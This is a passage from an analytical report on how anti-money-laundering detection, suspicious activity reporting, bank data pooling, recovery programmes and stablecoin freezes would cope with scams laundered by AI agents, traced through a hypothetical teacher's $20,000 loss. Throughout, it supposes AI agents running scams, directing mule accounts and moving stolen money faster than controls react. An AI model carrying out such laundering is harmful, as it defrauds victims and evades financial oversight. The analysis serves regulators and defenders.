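Real bank data is confidential, so most researchers can't do what Ahmad and Deodhar did, and many use synthetic data instead. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best-known sources, AMLworld. It simulates people, companies and banks that pay wages, buy goods and save. A few of these people are criminals who launder their income, partly through eight standard patterns such as sending money round in a circle.

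The simulator tracks every payment, so researchers know exactly which ones are laundering, a great advantage over real data. Altman and colleagues tested several models using the F1 score, the combined measure Ogunsusi used. The best score on each dataset ranged from 49% to 66% where laundering was more common, and from 24% to 28% where it was rarer. They attribute the drop mainly to laundering being rarer and schemes running longer. A patient agent would presumably choose slow schemes too.

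Later models have done better. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) lists a 2025 model that scored 76% on a higher-laundering version of the smallest dataset, compared with a best score of 63% in 2023. But AMLworld is a poor guide to scams. Its criminals make their money from nine sources, which include drugs, extortion and smuggling but not online scams.

Scores on synthetic data also depend heavily on who made the data. *TransXion* (2026) compares five detection models on several datasets, and all five scored above 90% on one and below 50% on another. The researchers argue that a good test should not let models succeed by spotting simple structures that real launderers would not leave.

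*AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a simulator of Australian banking, reports an F1 score of 90% and compares it favourably with the 66% on AMLworld. The comparison means little, because each team tested its models on its own data. The simulator inserts laundering according to written rules, including payments split to stay under a threshold, and the detector checks for signs of exactly that. The team also used the detection results to confirm that the inserted patterns were detectable. The score mostly shows that the detector can find what the simulator put there, and an agent that changes its approach would behave differently from a launderer who follows written rules.

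Real data has the opposite problem, because nobody knows for certain which accounts were criminal. A model learns from labels, which record whether each past account was found to be criminal. Ahmad and Deodhar labelled every account that was not a confirmed mule as legitimate, so the model learned to treat the behaviour of any mules the banks had missed as normal. The test also counts missed mules as legitimate, so the published error rates do not measure this mistake.

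If AI agents' mule accounts escape detection at first, each new round of training would teach the detection model to treat similar accounts as safe, so more of them could escape. Suspicious activity reports would only partly correct this, because they often record unconfirmed suspicions, as Östman and colleagues note. Victims' reports are better evidence, but they often arrive late.

### When criminals change their methods

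Östman and colleagues used their simulator to test what happens when launderers switch tactics. They simulated 100,000 accounts at 12 banks over 16 weeks, with 1,850 of the accounts involved in laundering. The launderers used three patterns for the first eight weeks and then changed to new ones. The researchers trained several models on the first eight weeks and tested them on later and later periods.

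Accuracy fell as the new behaviour took over, recovered for a while, then fell again. It recovered because the new schemes started with pieces of the old ones, such as many accounts paying into one. This is mildly encouraging, because a new laundering scheme still has to collect money and send it somewhere, so parts of an agent's method might be familiar even if the whole is new.

The experiment probably understates the difficulty, because its launderers changed tactics only once, on a schedule. Östman and colleagues say their simulator has no feedback loop in which criminals learn from detection and adjust, while an AI agent might adjust every day.

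Banks change more slowly. Kurshan and colleagues, who work at universities and financial firms, say that banks often take months, and sometimes years, to approve a new model internally. They base this on professional experience and give no measurements. The reviews are needed because a faulty model can cut off thousands of honest customers, but the delay was less of a problem when criminals also needed months to reorganise.

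### Pooling data between banks

Each bank sees only its own customers' payments. If an agent spread the teacher's $20,000 across ten banks, each might see an unremarkable $2,000. The operator of the payment system that connects the banks could see all ten transfers. Pooling information should help detect such spreading, whether a person or an agent is behind it.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, tested the idea with the Bank of England. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) introduces the experiment, and the Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* gives the results. The team simulated a year of payments in a country much like the UK, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight banks. An AI model trained on anonymised bank records generated the customers' ordinary payments.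 The team then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and experts' advice.

In the simulation, each bank had full information about its own customers. The payment system's operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with code numbers in place of names. The operator calculated a risk score for each account and passed it to the account holder's bank, which used it in its own model. To test detection of unfamiliar schemes, the team left three of the ten scheme types out of the training data.

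| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Unfamiliar schemes | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

BIS Innovation Hub describes the overall gain as 12%, which is the relative increase from 44% to 49%. Banks found about 50 more of every 1,000 criminal accounts. The gain was larger for unfamiliar schemes, at about 80 more per 1,000, and for schemes that spread money across many banks. Agents seem most likely to cause trouble in these two cases.

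Every approach flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so the gain did not come from sending analysts more alerts. Since about 1% of the accounts were criminal, the share of alerts that were right roughly equalled the share of criminal accounts found. About half the alerts were therefore wrong even with pooled information. These shares change with the number of accounts flagged. The payment system was right in 95% of its alerts when it flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, but in only 27% when it flagged enough to find 51% of the criminal accounts.

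The figures for unfamiliar schemes also come closest to measuring how new tactics would affect a bank's monitoring. Banks working alone found 52% of accounts in familiar schemes and 33% in unfamiliar ones. Some of that drop may be because the three types hidden from the software were harder to spot anyway. But human experts had already described those types, and a scheme that an agent invented might be harder still to spot.

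When the payment system's models had no labelled examples and simply looked for unusual activity, they found only 5% of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes, compared with 31% for models trained on other kinds of laundering. Between 92% and 95% of the alerts for unusual activity were false. Honest people often do unusual things too, so looking for strange behaviour is a poor way to detect agents.

An earlier BIS project, Aurora, reported a much bigger benefit from pooling, which the BIS Innovation Hub says could triple detection accuracy and cut false positives by 80%. However, Aurora compared pooled analysis with separate banks that used rules, while the banks in Hertha already had machine learning. Hertha's smaller gain is probably the better guide for a bank that already uses machine learning, and Aurora's larger gain for a bank that still depends on rules.

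Sharing also helped banks in other simulations. Altman and colleagues found that banks generally did better with a jointly trained model, and better still when they combined their transaction records. Östman and colleagues simulated 12 banks training a model together without exchanging customer data. This helped slightly, but much less than putting all the data in one place.

All this evidence comes from simulated payments. Hertha left out business accounts and cross-border payments, and its simulated criminals did not react to the new controls. The payment system would be unable to track the teacher's money once it was converted to stablecoins. After Aurora's first phase, the BIS Innovation Hub concluded that real-world trials were essential and that pooling faced legal, data-protection and technical obstacles. Hertha's approach also needs banks to report to the payment system which alerts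 proved correct, so slow or missing feedback would weaken it.

The BIS Innovation Hub suggests another use of the same data, which Hertha did not test. The payment system could start from a confirmed fraud and follow the money to connected accounts at other banks, instead of predicting which accounts are criminal. In the teacher's case, the search would begin with her report and the record of her payment.

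## Would suspicious activity reports arrive in time to matter?

A suspicious activity report would rarely arrive in time to stop a scam payment, whether a person or an AI agent ran the scam. US banks normally have 30 days to file one, and a mule account can be emptied within an hour. The reports mostly help investigators build cases later. Faster ways to freeze stolen money exist, but they generally require the victim to report the scam within about three days and the money to still be somewhere it can be frozen. AI agents are therefore a bigger threat to these faster methods than to the reports, which are already too slow.

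### From alert to investigator

Suppose an analyst at the shop worker's bank decides that the teacher's $20,000 looks like the proceeds of a scam. The analyst fills in a form that identifies the account holder, lists the payments and explains why they seem suspicious. The bank sends the form to FinCEN. The US regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) also requires the bank to keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request.

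The report then goes into a database, where it may sit until someone searches for a name or address in it. FinCEN (2026) counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Federal agencies with the data built into their own systems ran about 61.4 million of them.

Some reports reach investigators who haven't searched for them. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, leads or belongs to review teams in 94 federal court districts. The teams meet regularly to pick out reports worth pursuing and assign each lead to an agency (IRS, 2026). An investigator can then ask the bank for its records and start tracing the money.

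None of these steps stops a payment. The bank decides separately whether to block a suspicious transfer or restrict the account, and it doesn't need to file a report first.

### The deadlines and the $20,000

A US bank must report one or more suspicious transactions totaling at least $5,000. It has 30 days after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. These limits were still in force in August 2026.

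The 30 days normally start after the bank has reviewed the software's alert, because the FFIEC manual for bank examiners allows time for that review. The payment itself does not start the 30 days. The timeline below assumes the review takes five days.

| Time after the teacher pays | The money | The report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Most of it has gone to a crypto exchange | The software may have raised an alert |
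| 3 days | Probably in a self-hosted wallet | The alert is waiting for review |
| 5 days | Possibly in several wallets | The analyst finds grounds for suspicion |
| 35 days | Possibly cashed out | The report is due if the bank has a suspect |
| 65 days | Possibly cashed out | The report is due if the bank has no suspect |

The shop worker is an obvious suspect, so the 35-day deadline would apply. If he kept receiving scam money, the bank could file a follow-up report. Under the optional schedule in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), that report would be due about 155 days after the teacher's payment.

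These deadlines are maximums, and a bank can file on the day it becomes suspicious. If laundering is still going on, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately, which might protect the next victim who pays into the account. Much shorter deadlines could give investigators fresher leads, but they would do little to save the teacher's money, because even a report filed the same afternoon would come too late.

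### British and European reports can hold up a payment

UK law requires a report as soon as practicable and EU law requires one promptly, but neither sets a fixed number of days. Both also link the report to the payment more closely than US law does.

A UK bank that suspects it is about to move criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for a "defence against money laundering", or DAML. If the agency consents, the bank can make the payment without committing a laundering offence. The bank holds the money while it waits, and AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026) puts the average wait at 2.8 days.

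IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, about 7% of all UK reports. Refusals covered a record £382.6 million. The requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as account freezes, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. That is about one measure for every 28 requests.

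If the shop worker's account had been in Britain, a request for consent could have kept the teacher's money there, but only if the bank had become suspicious within the first hour. An agent that forwarded the money within seconds would leave the bank almost no time to ask. Small payments may also escape this control, because provisions introduced in 2023 let firms carry out some transactions below £1,000 without consent.

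EU firms must generally not carry out a suspicious transaction until they have reported it. Under a regulation that applies from July 2027, they may go ahead if the FIU has not objected within three working days. As in Britain, this helps only if the firm suspects the transaction before the money leaves.

### How often investigators use reports

US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The UK total for the year to March 2025 was 866,616, slightly below the previous year's and below the peak of about 901,000 in 2021–22. Banks filed about 85% of the UK reports, according to the annexes to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report*. Both countries produce roughly one report a year for every 70 to 80 people.

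Official figures for how often investigators use these filings range from about 12% to 94%, depending on what counts as use. The US figures below are for fiscal year 2025, and most of them combine suspicious activity reports with other filings, mainly the 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| IRS criminal cases in which investigators searched the data | 94% |
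| New IRS cases whose main subject appeared in a filing | 88.6% |
| Active FBI investigations of complex financial crime with links to filings | 38.8% |
| New IRS cases that began with a filing | 11.7% |

The 94% figure shows that searching the database is routine, but a search may turn up nothing useful. The 11.7% of new IRS cases that began with filings are better evidence that filings uncover crimes nobody was already investigating. Suspicious activity reports prompted 89.3% of those cases, or about one in ten of all new IRS cases. More often, investigators already had a suspect and used the data to learn more.

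The share of reports that anyone uses is harder to estimate. For five of its programmes, the FBI counted the year's suspicious activity reports that included people it was investigating. The total is about 20,000, or 0.4% of the reports filed. The true share must be higher, because this count leaves out other agencies, other FBI programmes and reports that become useful years later.

Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) estimated that investigators followed up about 10% of reports in the EU, a share that had not changed since 2006. The UK and the Netherlands received most of the reports at the time, so the estimate is a poor guide to the EU today, but it shows that the gap between reporting and investigation long predates AI agents.

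FinCEN also surveys people who search its data. Of the about 1,400 who replied in 2025, 91% found the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. People who rely on the data were also probably more willing to reply.

Convictions are also hard to interpret. IRS cases that used filings had a 98% conviction rate, but judging how much the filings contributed would require the rate for similar cases that did not use them. Banks often don't know what became of their reports, and in March 2025 the IRS started a programme to give them more feedback.

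### What a report assumes

The form works best when a bank can name someone. If the teacher's scam were an end-to-end AI scam, the report would still name the shop worker. He might lead investigators to whoever rented his login, but he may have dealt only with an AI agent and never learned who the operator was. If the account belonged to an invented person, the name wouldn't identify anyone, though a device, an internet address or the next account in the chain might still help.

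Other parts of the system also start from names. Section 314(a) lets US investigators ask thousands of financial firms at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In fiscal year 2025, investigators made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. This works well for finding a known person's accounts, but an investigator who has only a pattern of similar scams has no name to submit.

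In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting who owns them, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This makes it harder for investigators to find the person behind a mule account held by a shell company (a company with no real business).

The analyst also has to explain why the activity is suspicious, often knowing only part of what happened. The shop worker's bank sees $20,000 arrive and leave. The teacher's bank will know about the friendly stranger and the trading site only if she tells it. The two banks can prepare a joint report, which would give investigators the information from both.

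The size of a payment also affects whether a bank must report it. Suppose agents take $700 from each of 1,000 people and collect it in 70 mule accounts, $10,000 in each. Each victim's bank sees a single payment far below the $5,000 threshold, so it may report the payment but doesn't have to. Every mule account is above the threshold, because a bank must add up related transactions.

If the mules' banks spotted half the accounts, FinCEN would receive 35 reports about 35 apparently unconnected people, scattered among the 13,000 or so reports that arrive each day. If the same $700,000 had gone through one account, a single report would have shown the whole sum, and an investigator would have been much more likely to pick it up. UK and EU firms must report suspicions regardless of the amount, which would produce more reports about the victims' payments but would not connect them.

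Plenitude Consulting's *UKFIU Publishes June 2026 SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026) summarises British cases in which suspicious activity reports helped to link accounts, businesses, devices and people across separate investigations. If one set of agents ran all 70 accounts, shared devices or destinations might link them in the same way, even if the names on the accounts did not.

FinCEN's study of crypto investment scams shows that analysts can also find patterns across tens of thousands of reports. But the study came out in September 2026, eight months after the last of those reports and three years after the first. The reports it covered also involved much larger sums on average, so it is weaker evidence that analysts would notice very small scams.

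### Information sharing between banks

Banks could connect some of these accounts before anyone files a report. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered US financial firms share information with one another to identify possible money laundering, though it doesn't require them to. The shop worker's bank could ask the teacher's bank why she had sent the money, and if both banks acted quickly, it could learn about the trading site within hours.

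Banks appear to be using this power more. More than 65,480 suspicious activity reports mentioned it in fiscal year 2025, up 36% from the 48,223 that FinCEN counted a year earlier. Those reports were still only about 1.4% of the total. The number of registered firms grew from about 6,100 to 7,200, while the number that mentioned sharing in their reports stayed at roughly 1,690. Some firms may share information without mentioning it, but the increase seems to come mainly from firms that were already active.

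Britain has tried a more centralised approach. The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025/2026* covers Data Fusion, a project in which banks and the National Economic Crime Centre, a unit within the agency, share data. This looks better suited to thousands of small scams than having one bank question another about a single customer.

A US bank must not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, but it may discuss the facts behind it. US regulators confirmed this in September 2026, saying that a bank may, for example, tell a customer that a delayed payment may relate to suspected fraud. The teacher's bank could therefore warn her on the day it became suspicious, whether or not it planned to file a report.

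Sharing across borders is slower and rarer. FinCEN made 539 requests to foreign financial intelligence units in fiscal year 2025 and received 1,131 from them. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 4.8 million reports, even though romance-baiting operations often target victims in other countries.

### Reports drafted by AI

A language model can turn an analyst's notes and a list of payments into a readable narrative in seconds. The analyst could use the time saved to investigate the next alert. A model could also check that every draft includes the account numbers, internet addresses and crypto addresses that would help an investigator connect it with other reports. For a scam spread over 70 accounts, including these details consistently could be more useful than good prose.

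If AI makes reports quicker to write, there is a risk that banks will file more of them. US law protects banks from liability for filing a report, but they can face penalties for failing to file a required one. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties for all types of anti-money-laundering violation in fiscal year 2025. A cautious bank therefore has good reason to file when in doubt, and the time needed to write a report is one of the few things that discourage it. If AI drafting led firms to file 10% more reports, investigators would receive another 480,000 a year.

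Errors would also be hard to correct. A model might invent a plausible detail, such as a link between two customers, and the person concerned would never see the report, so could not dispute it. An analyst who checks the draft against the records can catch this, but careful checking uses up some of the time saved.

There appears to be no published test of whether investigators learn more from AI-drafted reports than from ordinary ones. AI seems likely to help where it extracts and links details, but to add noise where a bank uses it mainly to file more reports. Investigators can use AI to sort through the extra reports, but summaries won't help much if the reports contain nothing useful.

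### FinCEN's reforms

FinCEN proposed a major reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026. Its summary (FinCEN, 2026) says banks should be able to move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes FinCEN's acknowledgement that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

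The comment period closed on 9 June, and in July the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises. There appeared to be no final rule as of early December. The consultancy BDO expects firms to have roughly 12 months to comply after a final rule is issued, so the reform is unlikely to be in full effect before the end of 2027.

The proposal would not change the 30-day deadline. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, it also does not address the broader reporting requirements, feedback to banks, the use of AI tools or section 314(b). Its effect on AI-run scams would depend on what banks decided to treat as high-risk. Fraud is one of FinCEN's national priorities, which banks would have to consider, so some might put more effort into finding mule accounts. Others might treat customers who receive a few hundred dollars at a time as low-risk and monitor them less closely.

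FinCEN made some smaller changes in October 2025, when it told banks that they don't have to record why they decided against filing a report, or separately review whether the suspicious activity has continued after each report. This should reduce paperwork and perhaps some unnecessary filing. Banks might also look less often at mule accounts they have already reported, although their ordinary monitoring must still be able to detect further activity.

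FinCEN has also abandoned several plans to collect more information. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports that in October the agency dropped a 2020 proposal on self-hosted wallets and a proposal on mixers, services that pool crypto from many users to obscure its origin. In November it withdrew a plan to lower the threshold at which firms must collect and pass on identifying details for cross-border transfers. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* notes that the plan would have covered crypto too. A lower threshold would have been particularly relevant to scams that take small sums from many people.

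On 17 November FinCEN proposed new rules on how banks should get to know their customers. The FDIC (2026), a bank regulator, welcomed the added flexibility. Comments are due 60 days after the proposal is officially published, so it will not affect banks for some time either.

### Freezing and returning the money

A victim who acts quickly has better options than waiting for a suspicious activity report. They can first call their bank, which can ask the receiving bank to freeze or return the money. In the United States, they can also file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, whose Recovery Asset Team contacts the receiving bank. In 2024 the team acted on 3,020 cases worth $848.4 million and got $561.6 million (66%) frozen.

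That rate applies to a small group of promising cases. The centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, so the team acted on about one in 285. A case counts as a success if a bank froze the money, and victims do not always get all of it back.

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks financial intelligence units in other countries to intervene when money has gone abroad, but law enforcement has to refer the case first. In fiscal year 2025 the program handled 815 transactions worth $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million (50%), and victims got back $95.5 million of that during the year, about 26% of the amount reported.

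Most of these losses were much larger than the teacher's, and the average was about $445,000 per transaction. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague to divert a company's payment. Investment fraud accounted for 22%. A company often discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks to be paid, but the teacher may keep believing in her trading profits for months.

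Interpol's payment-stopping system, I-GRIP, lets police in one country ask police in another to block a transfer. In July 2024 a Singapore company sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier's account in Timor-Leste and discovered the fraud four days later. The authorities found and withheld $39 million within the next two days.

| Route | How to start it | How soon the victim should report |
|---|---|---|
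| Bank recall | Call the bank | Immediately, ideally within minutes |
| FBI Recovery Asset Team | File a complaint with the FBI's centre | Immediately; within 72 hours for transfers abroad |
| FinCEN Rapid Response Program | Report to US law enforcement | Within 72 hours for the best chance |
| Interpol's I-GRIP | Report to local police | Immediately, with no fixed cut-off |

Recovery depends on whether the money is still in an account that someone can freeze, so none of these time limits guarantees it. The Singapore company recovered most of its money after four days only because the criminals had left it there. An AI agent instructed to forward money on arrival would already have moved it.

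Faster laundering would mainly hurt victims who report quickly. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 victims report within a day, and 10 of those 20 currently get their money frozen. If AI agents moved money fast enough to halve that number, five more victims would lose their money. The other 80 would see little difference, because their money is usually gone by the time they report.

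Banks could offset some of this by contacting one another automatically as soon as a victim reports the scam, since software would probably move the money before staff could act on a request that waited for office hours. But a freeze at the shop worker's bank would stop only the money still in his account. Once the teacher's money had reached the crypto exchange, only the exchange could freeze it.

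## Could crypto exchanges and stablecoin issuers stop the money?

Crypto exchanges and stablecoin issuers can stop scam money, whether a person or an AI agent is moving it. An exchange can refuse to credit a deposit, and an issuer can freeze its tokens in almost any wallet. But they have to identify the right wallet while the money is still in it, and they often fail. Agents could leave them less time. In a scam like the teacher's, though, the longest delay is usually the weeks or months before the victim realises what has happened.

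### What an exchange does with a deposit

The teacher's money probably passes through two exchanges. The first sells stablecoins to the shop worker, and the second may receive them when somebody wants to turn them back into ordinary money.

The second exchange cannot refuse the transfer, because tokens sent on a blockchain arrive without the recipient's approval. It can only decide whether to add them to the customer's balance. Exchanges differ in the details, but a typical process looks like this.

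| Step | What happens | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software looks up the sending address, and the addresses that funded it, in a database of labelled addresses | Automatic |
| Scoring | Software gives the deposit a risk score | Automatic |
| Crediting | The customer receives a low-risk deposit at once, while a high-risk one waits | An analyst decides on the high-risk ones |
| Monitoring | Software looks for patterns, such as a customer who sells every deposit and withdraws the cash immediately | An analyst reviews the alerts |
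| Withdrawal | Software screens the destination and sends any details that the Travel Rule requires | An analyst reviews the exceptions |

The automatic steps take seconds and work the same way against an agent as against a person, but the human steps are easier to overwhelm. *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) by Global Ledger, which sells crypto-monitoring software, advises exchanges to review suspicious flows within 15 minutes. If an exchange received 100,000 deposits a day and flagged 1% of them, reviews of 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or full eight-hour shifts for about 31 analysts. If agents split the same money into many more deposits, the exchange would have to hire more analysts, flag a smaller share or make customers wait.

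Scores also depend on how much contact with dirty money counts as too much. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes a Singapore payment firm that received about $6.15 million in stablecoins from one outside wallet. A review found that this wallet had earlier received $200,000 from another wallet linked to terrorist financing. The suspect sum was about 3% of what the firm received. Software that flags such a small share will catch more launderers but also delay many honest customers.

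Another of FATF's cases shows how human review can help. An Indian exchange noticed a group of customers who connected from Southeast Asia, deposited stablecoins, sold them immediately, withdrew rupees and did nothing else. Staff phoned them and got no answer, but after repeated attempts on a messaging app they reached 21, who said they worked in construction, restaurants and similar jobs. India's FIU concluded that the customers were Indians in scam centres, sending their wages home. The investigation revealed compounds unknown to the authorities. A scam run end to end by AI would have no workers sending wages home, so it would not leave this trail.

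### The Travel Rule

The Travel Rule requires exchanges to share the sender's and recipient's details when they send crypto to each other, so a second exchange would receive the shop worker's real name. This would help an investigator find him, but it would not show that he had rented out his login. The rule also depends on exchanges verifying their customers' identities correctly.

The Travel Rule also needs supervisors who enforce it. Of the 91 jurisdictions that told FATF (2026) they had passed Travel Rule laws, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over compliance. The 83% adoption rate also covers only 109 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network. Another 58 did not answer the survey and some others ban crypto businesses, so the confirmed share of the whole network is about 44%.

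If the transfer goes to a self-hosted wallet, no firm at the other end can receive the details. FATF still expects the exchange to collect them from its own customer. Singapore also expects exchanges to take extra precautions, such as checking that the customer owns the wallet. That check can establish who controls the wallet at the time, but a mule could complete it on an operator's instructions.

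The Travel Rule applies only when a regulated firm takes part in a transfer, and two self-hosted wallets can exchange tokens without one. Wider adoption of the rule therefore can't guarantee an identified owner at every step, although Hannah Zacharias of 21 Analytics, which sells Travel Rule software, argues in Global Ledger's report that it does.

### Wallets that agents can hold

A self-hosted wallet is little more than a secret key and its address. Software can create one instantly, without a form, document or photograph. The blockchain checks only that the right key has signed a transfer, so an agent that holds the key can use the wallet as a person would. Agents acting for honest customers already use wallets this way.

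Global standards do not close this gap, because they place duties on firms rather than individuals. FATF considers transfers between self-hosted wallets a key weakness in the stablecoin system but cannot say how large they are, because companies' estimates differ too much. In FATF's July survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated these transfers as high risk, but only 31 of 133 said they collected data on them. Much of the concern is therefore probably based on individual cases rather than measurement.

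But the operator usually wants money that a landlord or a car dealer will accept. To get it, they have to sell the stablecoins through an exchange, which must check its customers, or through an informal broker, who may not.

Criminals don't always turn stablecoins into cash before using them. FATF reports that North Korean entities have used them directly in sales of military equipment and raw materials. *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a detective in Idaho who traced victims' money to a wallet also involved in payments for fraudulent websites. An AI-run scam might reinvest even more of its takings this way if its suppliers accepted stablecoins. It would still have to cash out its profits somewhere, unless stablecoins become much easier to spend.

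### Brokers and laundering networks

Many scammers hire others to cash out for them. Chinese-language laundering networks are the best-known providers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), Chainalysis estimates that these networks processed $16.1 billion through nearly 1,800 wallets in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion it thinks criminals laundered in crypto that year.

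The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites both Chainalysis's figure and a far higher one from TRM Labs, which says the networks processed more than $100 billion. TRM's figure for these networks is larger than Chainalysis's for all crypto laundering, so the two companies must be counting different things. Neither number is precise enough to show whether AI has changed the business.

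The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026) explains that the networks advertise on Telegram and rely on guarantee marketplaces, which hold a customer's payment in escrow. BeInCrypto's *Chinese-Language Networks Now Drive 20% of Crypto Money Laundering* lists six kinds of service, including informal currency dealers, gambling services and teams of money mules known as "motorcades".

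*Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration* (2025) explains why the motorcades are hard to detect. A motorcade spreads money among many ordinary people who have passed an exchange's identity checks, whereas a hacker's money usually stays within one gang. Their transactions look different, so a detector trained on hacks may miss the motorcades.

Agents could take over much of a laundering network's office work, such as quoting prices, dividing up payments and instructing mules, but they could not supply the account holders or the cash that a broker hands over. For now, an AI-run scam would be more likely to hire these networks than to replace them. Escrow lets strangers do business without trusting each other, and it might work just as well if the customer were an agent. No published case seems to show an agent hiring a launderer.

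This dependence gives investigators an opportunity. By Chainalysis's figures, each wallet handled an average of about $9 million in 2025, so closing one could disrupt many scams at once, however much AI they used. But the networks can open new wallets quickly. The wallet in the Idaho case belonged to Huione, a Cambodian financial group, and started operating in August 2025, three months after the US Treasury publicly called Huione a money launderer.

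### How fast stolen crypto moves

Most data on laundering speed comes from hacks, in which thieves break into an exchange or another crypto service. Global Ledger studied 255 hacks from 2025 that caused losses totaling $4.04 billion.

| Event | Time after the theft |
|---|---|
| Money first moves, fastest case | 2 seconds |
| Money first moves, average | 17 hours |
| Public learns of the hack, average | 36 hours |
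| First deposit at an exchange or mixer, average | 5.2 days |
| Last deposit at an exchange or mixer, average | 9.3 days |

A few slow cases probably raise these averages. In about 28% of the hacks, the thieves made their last deposit within a day. By the time of the study, almost half the stolen money had stopped moving or had never moved.

Software almost certainly carried out the two-second case, so automation has already removed the delay at the start of some thefts. The later delays seem deliberate. Global Ledger found that the average time to the last deposit rose from 8 days in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 days in the second, and it thinks hackers slowed down because victims were disclosing thefts sooner. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (2026) similarly found that criminals' money took a median of 10.5 days to reach a mixer, while other users' money took 2.8 hours.

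If hackers delay laundering on purpose, agents would not necessarily do it faster. They could wait just as long, with no boredom or living expenses to make them cash out sooner. The delay gives investigators time only if they already know which wallets to watch.

Global Ledger also found that hackers sent $453 million to centralised exchanges in the first half of 2025 and $77 million in the second. The amount fell mostly because hackers stole less. CoinMarketCap's *#Crypto Laundering Completes Within Minutes Before Hack Disclosure*, which repeats Global Ledger's earlier findings, gives losses of $3.01 billion for the first half, which leaves about $1.03 billion for the second. The share that reached exchanges still halved, from about 15% to 7.5%. Global Ledger suggests that hackers sent less to exchanges because they feared their deposits would be blocked, and the fall in the share may mean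 that screening deters some thieves.

There is little data on how quickly money leaves an exchange after arriving. The CoinMarketCap post says exchanges have 10 to 15 minutes to block a suspicious transaction, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

Comparable timings for scams are even harder to find, and the figures for hacks are a poor substitute because a hacked exchange usually knows within hours what it has lost and where the money went. But nobody may be looking for the teacher's $20,000 until she reports the scam, so the launderer has little reason to rush or hide.

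### How a stablecoin freeze works

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out every transfer of the token. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, have both built blacklists into their contracts. Once the issuer blacklists an address, the program rejects any attempt to move the issuer's tokens from that address, even with the wallet's key.

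Issuers can freeze stablecoins even in self-hosted wallets, which no bank or exchange controls. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) warns businesses that keeping their stablecoins off exchanges does not protect them from a freeze. A freeze should work equally well on an agent's wallet, since a program enforces it and the agent's arguments would have no effect.

A freeze can begin with a law enforcement request, a sanctions list or the issuer itself, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. A victim cannot order one. ICIJ reports that Kamlesh Mungekar, a San Diego man, lost more than $1 million to scammers posing as Indian police. In October 2025 he emailed Tether, identified the wallet and begged the company to freeze it. Tether replied that it was "not in a position to determine the validity of these transfers".

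Tether told ICIJ that it freezes wallets in coordination with law enforcement and does not act on outside companies' labels alone. It has reason to be cautious, because anyone could claim to be a victim in order to freeze a rival's money, and a premature freeze can alert suspects during an investigation. But under this policy, the teacher would first have to persuade a police officer to trace her $20,000 and contact Tether.

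After that, Tether can act fairly quickly. *Following the Frozen* (2025), by the blockchain security company BlockSec, examined 76 USDT addresses that Israel had ordered seized in terrorist-financing cases. Tether blacklisted 17 of them an average of 28 days before Israel published the orders, and the rest an average of 2.1 days afterwards. Tether might well take longer to act on a local police force's request about one retired teacher than on a government's counterterrorism order.

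There can also be a delay after Tether starts a freeze. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* reports that one freeze took 44 minutes to take effect, and that more than $78 million has moved during such delays.

### How much money freezes catch

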